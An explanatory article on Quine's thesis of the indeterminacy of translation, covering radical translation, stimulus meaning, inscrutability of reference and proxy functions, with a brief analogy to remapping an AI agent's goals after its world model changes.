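# Quine's indeterminacy of translation, the appeal to simplicity, and the interpretation of AI goals

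## What did Quine claim about translating an unknown language?

The indeterminacy of translation is a thesis in the philosophy of language that the American philosopher and logician Willard Van Orman Quine (1908–2000) set out at length in 1960. He claimed, roughly, that two people could each write a complete, working guide for translating a foreign language into English, and that the guides could conflict without any fact making one right and the other wrong.

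Quine used this claim about translation to make a point about meaning. Philosophers had long talked as though a sentence and its translation both express a "proposition" that belongs to neither language. As Quine (1992) put it in *Pursuit of Truth*, a proposition, if there is such a thing, is whatever a sentence shares with its translations. So one can find out whether meanings of this kind exist by asking what makes a translation correct.

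### A linguist with no dictionary

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist translating a language with no known relatives and no interpreters, a task he called radical translation. Field linguists hardly ever face it in this pure form, because they can usually find someone who interprets the language, at least haltingly, into a more familiar one. Quine excluded such help because it hides how little evidence the linguist has, which is only what people say and what anyone can see happening around them when they say it. He added that native speakers had no other evidence when they learned the language.

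A rabbit runs past and a villager says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a guess. When the next rabbit appears, she asks "Gavagai?" and watches whether the villager assents or dissents. She also has to guess which noises and gestures mean assent. One clue is that people will assent to a sentence in any circumstances in which they would volunteer it, so a villager should assent when she echoes the villager's own remark. If she has the signs wrong, the rest of her work will go badly and she will have to start again. Asking lets her learn much more than listening alone, an advantage Quine compared to that of physics, where one can experiment, over astronomy, where one can only observe.

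This method works well for observation sentences, which speakers accept or reject based on the present scene and on which all witnesses in the community agree. In 1960, Quine matched these sentences across languages by their stimulus meaning, the stimulations that would prompt a speaker to assent or dissent. The linguist can also make progress in translating "and", "or" and "not" by comparing when villagers accept a compound sentence with when they accept its parts.

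But most talk is about things like last year's flood or an unpaid debt, and nothing in view when people speak helps the linguist translate it. So she divides the recorded utterances into short recurring stretches, treats these as words, and pairs them with English words or constructions, guided by the sentences she has already translated. Quine called these pairings analytical hypotheses. Some equate one word with one word, while others treat an ending as a plural or give a word different translations in different contexts. Together they make up a dictionary and a grammar. Because a grammar lets sentences grow without limit, a finite set of hypotheses gives an English translation for each of the infinitely many sentences the villagers could utter. The result is a translation manual, a set of rules that pairs every sentence of one language with a sentence of another.

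In choosing these hypotheses, the linguist tries to avoid translations on which the villagers believe glaring falsehoods or their grammar is absurdly complicated. These two aims can conflict. Suppose the whole community firmly holds a sentence that her best hypotheses translate as "All rabbits are men reincarnate". She can accept the odd belief, or she can rework the hypotheses until the sentence comes out as a platitude, which makes her dictionary clumsier. Quine thought the odd translation acceptable only where avoiding it would take much more complicated hypotheses. How much more complicated is a matter of judgement, which Quine saw no hope of reducing to a procedure, because the values being weighed have no common measure.

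### Two manuals that both work

Suppose two linguists do all this independently, and each comes home with a manual that works perfectly well for talking and dealing with the villagers. Each manual, M1 or M2, is a function from the villagers' sentences to English ones. Each linguist claims that her function pairs sentences in a way that fits the behaviour of everyone concerned. Quine's 1992 version of the thesis is that both claims might be true even though nobody could alternate between M1 and M2. If someone translated a run of the villagers' sentences using M1 for one, M2 for the next, and so on, the English might be incoherent.

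In an invented example, villagers look over a poor field, say two sentences, and leave the field unsown for a year. Translation manual M1 gives "The ancestor who owns this field is tired" and "Tired ancestors must sleep for a year". Manual M2 gives "The soil in this field is exhausted" and "Exhausted soil must rest for a year". Either pair explains why the villagers leave the field unsown. But if one sentence is translated with M1 and the other with M2, the translations no longer explain it, since an ancestor's being tired is no reason, in English, to rest exhausted soil.

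This example is too small to establish anything. A few more questions, such as whether tired ancestors eat, would probably separate the manuals, and the linguist who favours ancestors would then have to change her translation of other sentences to fit the answers. Quine claimed that such changes could succeed across the whole language, for everything the speakers say and everything they are disposed to say. He wrote in 1960 that the rival translations would be utterly disparate, each excluded by the other manual, and that one might even be plainly true and the other plainly false, so long as no stimulation would encourage assent to either.

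Quine doubted that "same meaning" is a clear notion, so he could hardly state his thesis by claiming that two translations differ in meaning. His later wording, about alternation, avoids this problem because one can check, without using that notion, whether two English sentences can replace each other in an English conversation.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Indeterminacy of reference concerns what individual words refer to. The word "gavagai" might denote rabbits or undetached parts of rabbits. Wherever one is present, so is the other, so the villagers' yes and no answers fit both readings, and "Lo, a rabbit" remains a good translation of the whole sentence. Quine first called this the inscrutability of reference and later came to regard it as trivial and indisputable. His general method for producing such cases was the proxy function, which swaps each object for another while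 preserving the truth value of every sentence.

Holophrastic indeterminacy concerns whole sentences. The manuals conflict over how to translate a whole sentence, and only differences in how they translate other whole sentences make up for the conflict. Quine called this claim serious and controversial, and the tired ancestor example is a toy version of it. The rabbit example supports only the weaker claim, because the one-word sentence "Gavagai" has a firm translation, although "gavagai" became the emblem of the entire doctrine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* points out that *Word and Object* did not explicitly separate the two claims. In some late writings, Quine described the holophrastic thesis as a conjecture.

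Underdetermination is the claim that rival scientific theories may be compatible with all possible observations. One of Quine's examples comes from the mathematician Henri Poincaré. In one theory, space is infinite and rigid bodies keep their size as they move. In the other, space is a finite sphere in which bodies shrink uniformly as they move away from the centre. No observation could decide between the two, because any measuring rod in the finite sphere would shrink as well.

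Quine thought this resemblance to translation was misleading, because he held that the indeterminacy of translation is additional to the uncertainty in physics. Even if we chose one of the rival theories of the world, however arbitrarily, and used it to settle every question of physics, the choice between the translation manuals M1 and M2 would remain open. Quine was also prepared to believe that there are facts about reality that humans cannot discover, so a physicist who cannot decide between two theories may be missing something. He thought there were no such hidden facts about meaning. The linguist Noam Chomsky rejected this contrast between physics and meaning.

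### Why no fact decides

Quine's argument has two premises. The first is that there is no more to the meaning of what people say than an observer could gather from their "overt behavior in observable circumstances". He bases this on how people learn a language. A child listens to others, tries things out, and gets encouragement or correction from people who can observe only what the child does and the situation they share. Whatever goes on in the child's head between those occasions makes no difference to whether the child has mastered the language.

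The other premise is physicalism, the view that physical facts fix all the facts there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Quine writing in 1981 that nothing happens in the world, not even "the flicker of a thought", without some redistribution of microphysical states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* illustrates the idea with temperature. Once the average kinetic energy of the molecules is fixed, so is the temperature, and there is nothing further to know about it. Quine therefore holds that there is a "fact of the matter" about which of two claims is true only if the difference between them corresponds to some physical difference in the world.

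If M1 were right and M2 wrong, then by physicalism some physical difference would have to make it so. By the premise about behaviour, the only physical differences that bear on meaning are those that would show up in what speakers do or are disposed to do. Both manuals fit all of those actions and dispositions, so nothing makes M1 right and M2 wrong, and a linguist who wonders which is correct isn't missing any information. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Quine doubts whether there is a determinate meaning to discover, not whether people have the skills or tools to discover what a speaker means.

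Quine did not extend this to every guess the linguist makes. He considered the match between "Gavagai" as a whole and "There's a rabbit" a genuine hypothesis, which further observations of rabbits could refute. But a typical analytical hypothesis, in his view, lacks even "an objective matter to be right or wrong about".

Physicalism alone would not establish Quine's claim that translation is indeterminate, since brains are physical too. The right manual might be the one that matches the speakers' neural wiring, or the one a fluent bilingual uses. Quine granted that a bilingual has her own way of matching sentences, somewhere in her nerves. But a second bilingual could match them in an incompatible way and still speak each language exactly as the first does. The two would differ only in how they translate, so Quine concluded that neither suggestion picks out a right manual. His argument works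 only for readers who already accept that differences in wiring which never affect how someone speaks a language are not differences in meaning.

The thesis therefore depends mostly on the premise about behaviour. Critics had complained that it was a consequence of Quine's behaviourism, and he agreed, but he denied that this was a reason to give behaviourism up. In psychology one may or may not be a behaviourist, he wrote, but in linguistics one has no choice. The argument from language learning strongly supports the claim that public behaviour is the only evidence a learner has. A reader can accept that and still doubt the larger claim that public behaviour is all there is to meaning.

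### Translation remains possible

Quine claimed that translators might succeed in more than one way. He counted a translation manual as good if conversation runs smoothly, the villagers' reactions are often predictable, negotiations succeed, and what people report is coherent and plausible. By that test, translators succeed all the time. Some philosophers have nevertheless taken him to deny that anyone ever translates correctly, or even that people understand one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this reading to a picture of communication in which a speaker has a determinate meaning in mind and passes it to the hearer. On that picture, communication is impossible without determinate meanings.

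By the same test, many manuals are bad. If villagers look bewildered or give answers that seem unrelated to the question, the linguist has reason to think she has gone wrong. Quine called manuals better or worse where others would call them right or wrong. He did not expect rival manuals to cause trouble in practice, because a translator assumes that the villagers think much as she does until she has evidence that they don't, and reads her own habits of speech into theirs wherever they fit. Quine wrote that the translator is "bound to impose about as much as he discovers".

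### What simplicity might be doing

A translator imposes simplicity, among other things. When two manuals fit equally well, she chooses the simpler one, and there are three different accounts of what this achieves. Simplicity may be evidence, in which case the simpler manual is more likely to be the true one. It may be part of the definition of correctness, in which case a manual is correct partly because it is the simplest one that fits. Or it may be a convenience, in which case the simpler manual is only easier to use.

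Quine mainly treated simplicity in translation as a convenience. Linguists prefer to translate a short expression as "rabbit" and a long one as "rabbit part", on the ground that conspicuous whole things are more likely to have simple names. Quine accepted this rule of thumb but objected to mistaking it for "a substantive law of speech behavior". In his later book, however, he appealed to simplicity as evidence. He advised against ascribing a needlessly complicated grammar to the villagers because it would be bad psychology. They had learned the language, presumably with minds much like ours, so it must have been simple enough to learn. The two remarks are consistent if learnability rules out some translation manuals but leaves several others, and simplicity is then only a way of choosing among those. Neither remark settles whether several would be left.

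A similar problem arises for artificial agents. An engineer may define an agent's goal using the basic objects in the agent's model of the world, such as the number of boxes on shelves. Later, a better model replaces the old one and contains only surfaces, masses and positions. AI researchers call this an ontological crisis. The goal now needs a map from the states or objects of one model to those of the other, much as the linguist needed a translation manual. Several maps may agree about every shelf the agent has dealt with so far but disagree about a crushed carton or one hanging half over the edge. Quine's case is stricter, because his rival manuals agree on all possible behaviour, not only past behaviour. A designer who picks the simplest map has to decide whether its simplicity is evidence of what the goal was all along, is part of what makes it the goal, or just saves effort.

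## What does a speaker's behaviour settle?

Two translation manuals can conflict only where the speakers' behaviour is compatible with both, so the scope of Quine's thesis depends on how much that behaviour settles. In 1960 he thought it settled a fair amount, including the translation of many short sentences about the speaker's present surroundings and of the words for "not", "and" and "or". By 1992 he had given up part of his reason for thinking this.

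### Asking questions

Before the linguist can learn anything from a villager's assent or dissent, she has to work out which is which. She can't rely on gestures, since, as Quine pointed out, the Turkish gestures for yes and no are nearly the reverse of the English ones. Suppose the villagers keep answering her questions with either "Evet" or "Yok". She can try two tests, though neither is conclusive. She can echo the villagers' own remarks back to them and see which reply she gets. She can also answer their remarks herself, sometimes with "Evet" and sometimes with "Yok". People tend to take agreement more calmly than contradiction, so the word that causes less fuss is probably "yes".

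The linguist has to ask questions because people volunteer only one remark at a time. A villager who sees a white rabbit might say the equivalent of "Animal", "White" or "Rabbit", and a linguist who only listened would never learn that he would have accepted the other two. In an invented example, she asks the villagers two of their own one-word sentences, "Gavagai?" and "Tovu?", in four scenes, and compares their answers with her own answers to three English questions.

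| Scene | "Gavagai?" | "Tovu?" | "Rabbit?" | "White?" | "Animal?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White rabbit | assent | assent | yes | yes | yes |
| Brown rabbit | assent | dissent | yes | no | yes |
| White goat | dissent | assent | no | yes | yes |
| Brown goat | dissent | dissent | no | no | yes |

The speaker's answers to "Gavagai?" match the linguist's own answers to "Rabbit?", and the speaker's answers to "Tovu?" match hers to "White?". She would have learned nothing from the first scene alone, since every answer in it is the same. Four scenes still don't prove the match, because "Gavagai" could mean "Small animal", and she would need a squirrel to find out. Even a perfect match would translate only the whole sentence and leave open whether the word refers to rabbits or to their parts.

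### Stimulus meaning

In Quine's view, the linguist matches stimulations rather than rabbits, because a villager might assent at the sight of a convincing fake and might not assent to a real rabbit in bad light. For vision, Quine took a stimulation to be the changing pattern of light that strikes the eyes over a short period. The period can't be a single instant, because a rabbit image flashed in the middle of a rabbitless scene might not prompt assent. He called the longest period that counts as one stimulation the modulus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces his focus on stimulations to his naturalism, since according to science all our information about the world comes through our sensory receptors.

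The stimulation must also prompt the answer, not just accompany it. A villager who knows that a friend is away tracking a giraffe will assent all day to a sentence reporting this, whatever is in front of him. The linguist therefore tests whether the stimulation changes the answer. If the villager dissents from a sentence S, then assents to it when she presents a stimulation s and asks again, she can conclude that s prompted the assent.

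Quine based his definition of stimulus meaning on this test. A stimulation s belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of S, for a given speaker, if there is another stimulation s′ such that the speaker would dissent if asked S after s′, and would assent if then given s and asked S again. Swapping assent and dissent gives the negative stimulus meaning. The stimulus meaning of S is the ordered pair of these two classes. The definition needs both because many stimulations, such as a poor glimpse, belong to neither, so neither class can be worked out from the other. The pair is relative to a speaker, a date and a modulus. Its classes include stimulations that will never occur, because stimulus meaning describes how the speaker is disposed to answer, much as "soluble" describes sugar that never gets wet.

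Stimulus meaning reveals more about some sentences than others. Speakers assent to or dissent from an occasion sentence, such as "His face is dirty", only when something in the present scene prompts them, and they need a new prompt each time. They can assent again later to a standing sentence, such as "The crocuses are out", without a new prompt. The difference is one of degree, since "The *Times* has come" needs a new prompt every day and "The crocuses are out" only every year. The less often a sentence needs a new prompt, the less its stimulus meaning reveals about it.

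Observation sentences are the occasion sentences whose stimulus meanings are nearly the same for every speaker. The stimulus meaning of "Red" varies very little between speakers, that of "Rabbit" a little more, and that of "Bachelor" a great deal. An English speaker will assent to "Bachelor" on seeing certain faces, but which faces depends on whom he knows, so a linguist who collected examples would find no common feature in them.

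### How background knowledge gets in

If a speaker's answers depended only on how he understood a sentence, its stimulus meaning would be close to what people ordinarily call its meaning. But his answers also depend on what else he knows. A villager who saw rabbits in a field an hour ago may assent to "Gavagai?" when he sees only a movement in the grass. The linguist, who didn't see the rabbits, would not say yes to "Rabbit?" on seeing the same movement. She can filter out differences like this by asking other villagers at other times.

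The linguist can't filter out what everyone in the village knows. Quine took an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, his former student. Suppose a local fly keeps close to rabbits, and the villagers recognise it from a distance by its long wings and erratic flight. When they see the fly beside an animal they can barely make out, they assent to "Gavagai?". The sight of the fly beside a blurred animal then belongs to the stimulus meaning of "Gavagai" for the whole village, but not to that of "Rabbit" for the linguist.

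Quine saw no experiment that could separate what the villagers know about flies from what "Gavagai" means. Perhaps they learned a fact about the fly and kept the old meaning, or perhaps they changed the meaning so that the fly would count. He thought that even a complete history of how they came to know about the fly would not favour either description.

Exact sameness of stimulus meaning is therefore too strict a test even for "Gavagai" and "Rabbit". The linguist accepts a close match and attributes the remaining differences to interference that she hopes to explain later. She does this partly because she expects people who live among rabbits to have a short expression for them. That expectation is reasonable, but she held it before she began translating, so even her most secure translations depend partly on her assumptions about people.

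### "Not", "and" and "or"

The linguist can find some logical words by comparing a speaker's verdicts on different sentences. If adding "ka" to a short sentence makes speakers reject it when they accepted it before, and accept it when they rejected it before, then "ka" expresses negation. A word expresses "and" if speakers accept the compound exactly when they accept both parts. Quine's test for "or" is that speakers reject the compound exactly when they reject both parts. It uses rejection because someone can accept "A hare or a rabbit made these tracks" without accepting either half. The test sentences have to be short because people lose track of long ones.

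These tests rule out a people who sincerely believe plain contradictions. If the villagers accept a sentence that the linguist translates as "p and not p", their acceptance is evidence that she has mistranslated "and" or "not". Dolan (1967) points out in *A Note on Quine's Theory of Radical Translation* that a good manual may still translate some sentences as contradictions, so long as the villagers don't accept them. He also doubts that the tests are purely behavioural, because they apply to sentences and *Word and Object* gives no behavioural test for which strings of sounds are sentences.

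Quine did not extend the tests to "all" and "some". Whether all Fs are Gs depends on which objects "F" and "G" are true of, and stimulus meaning doesn't determine which objects those are.

### The list of 1960, and Dolan's complaint

In *Word and Object*, Quine listed four things the linguist can do without analytical hypotheses:

1. She can translate observation sentences, with the usual uncertainty of generalising from samples.
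2. She can translate truth functions, which are connectives such as "and" that make the truth of a compound depend only on the truth of its parts.
3. She can recognise the sentences that villagers accept after any stimulation whatever, which Quine called stimulus-analytic, and those they always reject.
4. She can find out whether two occasion sentences have the same stimulus meaning for one villager, even if she can't translate either.

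The third result is weaker than it may look, because "There have been black dogs" would pass the test along with "2 + 2 = 4". Quine illustrated the fourth with a Martian who never learns when to say "Bachelor" or "Unmarried man", but who could still discover that any one English speaker gives the same answers to both. Yet two expressions can get the same answers from a speaker without having the same meaning in the ordinary sense. An explorer might know a peak seen from Tibet as "Everest" and a peak seen from Nepal as "Gaurisanker", and then discover that they are the same mountain. From then on the two names have the same stimulus meaning for him, although his discovery was about geography.

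The analytical hypotheses should respect all four results, though Quine tolerated some exceptions if they made the hypotheses neater. He also said the list did not cover all the evidence. The linguist could settle in the village and learn the language as a child does. Once bilingual, she could translate every occasion sentence, including those like "Bachelor", by finding an English sentence with the same stimulus meaning for her.

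Dolan thought this last step damaged the whole argument. One bilingual is not enough to check a manual, because a person's history can give unrelated sentences the same stimulus meaning for them. Someone who caught a rabbit at the age of twelve might give the same answers to "Gavagai" and to "An animal of the sort I caught when I was twelve". So every occasion sentence in the villagers' language must have an English sentence that matches it in stimulus meaning for all the bilinguals.

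If bilinguals don't agree, the check is useless. If they do, their agreement needs an explanation, because people can become bilingual without help from other bilinguals, and the four results don't determine how to translate a sentence like "Bachelor". Dolan found it implausible that inborn ways of organising language explain the agreement, and concluded that learners use evidence that Quine's criteria leave out. If so, the full evidence may rule out rival translation manuals even if those criteria allow them.

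This is a good objection to the list, although Quine had already called it incomplete. The objection is weaker against the thesis itself, which concerns everything speakers are disposed to say. Bilinguals may agree about "Bachelor" because speakers of both languages connect the word with what they say about weddings and wives, and those connections are public behaviour too. But Dolan is right that Quine needs a further argument, beyond the four results, to show that all behaviour leaves room for rival manuals.

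### Where is the stimulus?

Quine found another problem in his own definition. He had matched "Gavagai" with "Rabbit" because the same stimulations prompt assent to both. In his later terminology, a stimulation is the activation of some set of a person's sensory receptors. The linguist and the villager have no receptors in common, so they can't share a stimulation. Calling their stimulations similar would assume that people's nerve endings are arranged in roughly the same way, and Quine thought such anatomical details shouldn't matter. He had voiced this worry as early as 1965.

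In 1981 Quine tried to avoid the comparison by defining observation sentences for one speaker at a time. Suppose a speaker says yes to a sentence when asked on one occasion. The sentence is observational for him if he would also say yes when asked on any other occasion when the same total set of his receptors fires. The same must hold when he says no. A sentence is observational for a community if it is observational for each member.

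At a conference in 1988, the philosopher Lars Bergström objected that a sentence could pass this test for every member of a group even though they gave different answers in the same situation. Quine accepted the objection and was surprised to have missed it, because he had given an example himself in 1974. The sentence "I just felt a nibble" passes the test for each person fishing from a boat, but only the one whose line moved will assent, so a linguist on the bank would have nothing public to match the sentence with.

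Davidson had proposed a different solution in 1986, moving the stimulus outside the body. He located it in the nearest common cause of the two people's behaviour, such as the rabbit or, where there is no suitable object, the situation they share. Modée, in *Observation sentences and joint attention*, follows Davidson in calling Quine's theory proximal, because it locates the ultimate source of stimulation in private experience. A distal theory locates it in objects and events that anyone can observe.

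Quine granted that he was free to put the stimulus where Davidson did, since he could talk about rabbits as legitimately as about nerve endings. He declined because he wanted to trace how sensory evidence leads to scientific theory, and because he found the idea of a shared situation too vague. The first reason is about knowledge in general, so someone interested only in translation could accept it and still prefer Davidson's stimulus.

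Quine eventually stopped requiring the linguist and the villager to share stimulation. "Rabbit" has a stimulus meaning for the linguist, "Gavagai" has one for the villager, and nobody has to compare them. The linguist hears "Gavagai" when she might have said "Rabbit" in the villager's position. She tries the word on other such occasions and keeps the translation if the villagers approve. Quine called this ability to imagine oneself in another's position empathy, and he thought parents rely on it when they judge whether a child has used a sentence correctly. He had long compared speakers of a language to bushes trimmed to the same outward shape but with different branches inside. He now allowed that speakers' sensory receptors could differ as much as their inner wiring.

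Quine answered Bergström's objection by adding that the members of a group must also agree in their verdicts when they witness the occasion. We judge whether someone counts as a witness by imagining ourselves in that person's place. In practice this brings Quine close to Davidson, because the linguist imagines being where the villager stands and how the scene in front of them both looks from there.

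Philosophers still disagree about whether any version works. George (2004) argues that Quine never found an account of language use that did what he wanted, and that alternatives inspired by Davidson and by the philosopher John McDowell also fall short. *Observation Sentences Revisited* (Kemp 2020) proposes replacing stimulus meaning with a "stimulus field", which is meant to respect Quine's constraints while letting observation sentences play the role he intended.

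### What stays determinate

In 1960, Quine treated the linguist's translation of "Gavagai" as factually correct if its stimulus meaning closely matched the original's. He admitted in 1992 that giving up shared stimulus meaning blurs this special factual status of observation sentences. The only things he still called "utterly factual" were how fluently people converse and how effectively they negotiate when they use a given translation manual.

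That is still enough to rule out many manuals. A linguist who translates "Gavagai" as "Owl" will soon confuse the villagers, and Quine still expected rival manuals to agree most firmly about observation sentences. Tests that compare one villager's answers with each other also still work, because they never required two people to share a stimulation. They include the tests for "not", "and" and "or", though by 1992 Quine claimed only that they give the linguist "a plausible line" on these words. But he no longer had a separate standard for translating observation sentences. "Rabbit" is a good translation of "Gavagai" because people who use it get on well with the villagers, and two conflicting manuals could meet that standard equally well.

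## Why does matching behaviour not fix what a word refers to?

After translating the remark "Gavagai" as "There's a rabbit", the linguist will naturally write "gavagai: rabbit" in her dictionary. Quine thought the villagers' behaviour did not settle this entry, because several other entries would fit their remarks just as well.

### Parts and stages

Instead of a whole rabbit, the word could refer to an undetached rabbit part, such as an ear still on the rabbit's head, or to a rabbit stage, a brief slice of the rabbit's life. Both are present whenever a rabbit is. In 1960 Quine added two odder candidates: rabbithood, the property that rabbits share, and the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits. Pointing can't separate these candidates, because someone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it, at its present stage, at a bit of the scattered object, and at a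 place where rabbithood appears.

The obvious way to settle what "gavagai" refers to is to ask about sameness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test in which the linguist points to a rabbit's ear and to its foot and asks, "Is this gavagai the same as that gavagai?" The ear and the foot are different parts of the same rabbit, so a yes seems to establish that "gavagai" refers to whole rabbits.

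But she asked the question in the villagers' language, so she had already decided which of their expressions means "is the same as". A rival linguist could translate that expression as "is part of the same rabbit as". On his translation, she asked whether the ear and the foot are parts of the same rabbit, and someone who talks about parts should say yes. Counting has the same problem, as this invented comparison shows.

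| What the villager says | If "gavagai" means rabbit | If it means rabbit part | If it means rabbit stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This gavagai is the same as that one" | They are the same rabbit | They are parts of the same rabbit | They are stages of the same rabbit |
| "There is one gavagai here" | There is one rabbit here | There are parts of one rabbit here | There are stages of one rabbit here |

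Quine holds that the words for "same", "one" and "another" belong to a single apparatus with pronouns and plural endings, and that the linguist has to translate all of it together. She can't use the villagers' word for "same" to test her translation of "gavagai" unless she can translate "same" independently. Watching them apply the word to goats and huts won't settle its translation, since goats and huts have parts and stages too.

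### White rabbits and white feet

The philosophers Gareth Evans (1975) and Jerry Fodor (1993) pressed this kind of objection further by looking at how predicates combine. A linguist can easily protect an odd translation of one word by adjusting her translation of another, but the second word also appears in other sentences, and the adjustment has to work there too.

Suppose, to illustrate the argument, that the linguist has translated the sentence "Tovu" as "White", and a brown rabbit with one white foot is sitting in the grass. She asks "Tovu gavagai?" and the villagers say no. If "tovu" means "white" and "gavagai" means "rabbit part", they should have said yes, because the foot is a white rabbit part. If "gavagai" means "rabbit", she would expect them to say no.

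A defender of the rabbit-part translation can say that "tovu" means "part of a white animal", which makes "no" the right answer. But the villagers also call clouds and pebbles "tovu", so he has to extend the entry to "part of a white animal, or white and not part of an animal". A brown hut with a white door will require another clause.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard defended Quine by arguing that however many such sentences the critics produce, someone can always find further translations that fit. These translations may seem complex or unnatural, but the villagers might still think that way.

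Rival translation manuals do seem to fit the speakers' behaviour, but they are more complex, though a clever linguist can limit the added complexity. If she takes nouns to refer to parts of things, she can avoid adding clauses by adopting one rule, which is to read every predicate as describing the whole that the part belongs to. "Tovu", ordinarily translated as "white", then means "belongs to a whole that is white", and the words for "heavy" and "wet" follow the same pattern. But to apply the rule, she has to know what counts as a whole, and the wholes are rabbits, huts, pebbles and clouds, the same objects that appear in the ordinary dictionary. Her manual is therefore the ordinary one with an extra step added to each entry.

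That complexity is a real disadvantage for anyone writing in English. It is less clearly an objection to the manual itself, since a linguist whose own language had short words for parts and only clumsy phrases for wholes might complain about the ordinary dictionary instead. Whether complexity could make a manual incorrect, and not just tiresome, is a separate question. Evans and Fodor can still point out that translating "gavagai" as "rabbit" avoids this complexity.

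### Five oxen

Nobody has met a people who talk about rabbit parts in this way, but Quine gave an example from a real language in his essay "Ontological Relativity", first published in 1968.

Japanese speakers count things with the help of small words called classifiers. "Five oxen" is *go-tō no ushi*, where *go* means "five", *ushi* is the word for oxen, *no* links the two halves, and *tō* is a classifier for large animals. Pencils take a different classifier, *hon*. One can explain these words in two ways:

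- The classifier belongs with the numeral. *Go-tō* is the form of "five" that speakers use for large animals, and *ushi* is a term like "ox", true of each single animal.
- The classifier belongs with the noun. *Ushi* is a mass term like "cattle", and *tō* divides what it covers into units that one can count, as "head" does in "five head of cattle".

Under both explanations, the whole phrase translates as "five oxen". On the first, *ushi* by itself is true of individual oxen, while on the second it is true of cattle in bulk. The two readings of the classifier compensate for this difference, much as the rival linguist compensated for "rabbit part" by retranslating "same".

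The example is less extreme than the rabbit one, because both explanations are about the same animals and neither would seem outlandish to a Japanese speaker. The grammar of other Japanese nouns might also give linguists a reason to prefer one explanation. But the example does show that, in a language people speak, a difference in how one word is interpreted can be offset by a difference in how the rest of the phrase is interpreted.

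### Replacing every object at once

Evans and Fodor could always look for one more word that the rival linguist had forgotten to retranslate. Quine's later argument leaves no such word, because it reinterprets all the names and predicates at the start by a single rule. The rule is a proxy function, which assigns each object one stand-in that no other object shares. Nimtz (2005) points out in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* that the step from rabbits to rabbit parts is not a proxy function, since each rabbit has many parts. That is why the rival linguist had to adjust "same" separately, and why objections to the rabbit example don't carry over to the general argument.

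In an invented case, a yard contains three animals: Tabitha the cat, Rex the dog and Nan the goat. Tabitha and Rex are asleep and Nan is awake. The proxy function sends Tabitha to Rex, Rex to Nan, and Nan to Tabitha. Each name now refers to the proxy of the animal it originally named, and "sleeps" is true of the proxies of the animals that are asleep.

| Sentence | Object the name used to denote | Did "sleeps" hold of it? | Object the name now denotes | Does "sleeps" now hold of it? |
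|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tabitha sleeps" | Tabitha | yes | Rex | yes |
| "Rex sleeps" | Rex | yes | Nan | yes |
| "Nan sleeps" | Nan | no | Tabitha | no |

On the new reading, "sleeps" holds of Nan, who is awake, because she is the proxy of Rex, who is asleep. "Nan sleeps" stays false, because "Nan" now denotes Tabitha, and Tabitha is the proxy of Nan. "Something sleeps" is still true and "Everything sleeps" is still false.

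The function has to be one-to-one. If it sent both Rex and Nan to Tabitha, "sleeps" would have to be true of Tabitha because Rex is asleep, and false of her because Nan isn't.

The same thing works for any number of objects and predicates. Let D be the set of objects that the language is about, and let f be a one-to-one map that sends each object d in D to its proxy f(d). The new reading has two rules:

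- A name that used to denote d now denotes f(d).
- A predicate P now holds of f(d) exactly when P used to hold of d. If P takes two objects, like "chases", it now holds of f(d) and f(e) exactly when it used to hold of d and e, and similarly for three or more.

"Not", "and" and "is the same as" keep their meanings. "Every" does too, except that it now ranges over the proxies.

The proof that every sentence keeps its truth value uses induction, which means checking the simplest sentences and then each way of building longer ones. Sentences with "every" contain variables, so the proof must also cover formulas such as "x sleeps". It must show that a formula has the same truth value on the old reading, when x stands for d, as on the new reading, when x stands for f(d), and likewise for any other variables.

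1. **Simple formulas.** Take P(t), where t is a name or variable that used to stand for d. The formula used to be true exactly when P held of d. Now t stands for f(d), and by the second rule P holds of f(d) exactly when it used to hold of d. The same reasoning covers predicates that take several objects.
2. **Identity.** "s is the same as t" used to be true exactly when s and t stood for one object. If they did, they now stand for one proxy. If they stood for two objects, they now stand for two proxies, because f is one-to-one.
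3. **"Not" and "and".** The truth value of "not A" depends only on that of A, and the truth value of "A and B" only on those of A and B. If the parts keep their truth values, so does the compound.
4. **"Every".** "For every x, A" used to be true exactly when A was true with x standing for each d in D. If the claim holds for A, then A has the same truth value on the new reading with x standing for f(d). The new reading has no objects besides these proxies, so "For every x, A" keeps its truth value.

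"Or", "if" and "some" need no separate steps, because we can define them using "not", "and" and "every". Any sentence of the language takes finitely many of these steps to build, so it keeps its truth value.

The proof covers only a language with this much grammar. English also has constructions such as "Ann believes that" and "it is possible that", and the four steps don't apply to them. Quine applied his argument to theories already rewritten in this logical form, and he granted that one can't tell what exists according to a theory with further constructions until someone has translated those constructions into that form.

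A translation must also give sentences the right truth values when circumstances change. "Tabitha sleeps" should become false when Tabitha wakes. Nimtz therefore applies the two rules in every possible situation. In a situation where Tabitha is awake, the reinterpreted "sleeps" is not true of her proxy, Rex, so "Tabitha sleeps" is false on both readings. Each sentence is true in the same situations as before, so the villagers have no reason to change their answers.

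### Everything except the cat

One of Quine's favourite proxies for a thing was its cosmic complement, the whole physical universe except for that thing. No two things have the same complement, so the map from things to complements is one-to-one. Suppose "Tabitha" denotes everything except the cat Tabitha, and "sleeps" is true of the complement of anything asleep. Then "Tabitha sleeps" says that everything except Tabitha is the complement of something asleep, which is true exactly when Tabitha is asleep. "Tabitha is on the mat" likewise relates the complement of the cat to the complement of the mat, and it is true exactly when the cat is on the mat. Quine also mentioned singletons, sets with only one member, so that "Tabitha" could denote the set containing just the cat.

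Quine agreed that people learned the word "rabbit" by looking at rabbits, and that it still makes them think of rabbits. He thought nobody could have learned the language otherwise. But he argued that this does not settle what the word refers to, because people learned to connect the sight of a rabbit with the sentence "There's a rabbit". Whatever the word "rabbit" denotes, the stimulation, in his words, "remains as rabbity as ever", so people can go on using the sentence in the same scenes.

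Quine thought the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem made the point in a more extreme form. The strengthened version he used applies to a theory that can be stated in a finite list of axioms, written with predicates and variables but no names. It provides a way to reinterpret the predicates so that the theory is only about the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and its truths stay true. The method doesn't give each old object its own number, which would be impossible for a theory that includes the irrational numbers, because there are more of them than whole numbers. Quine added that nobody could have arrived at science by thinking of it this way.

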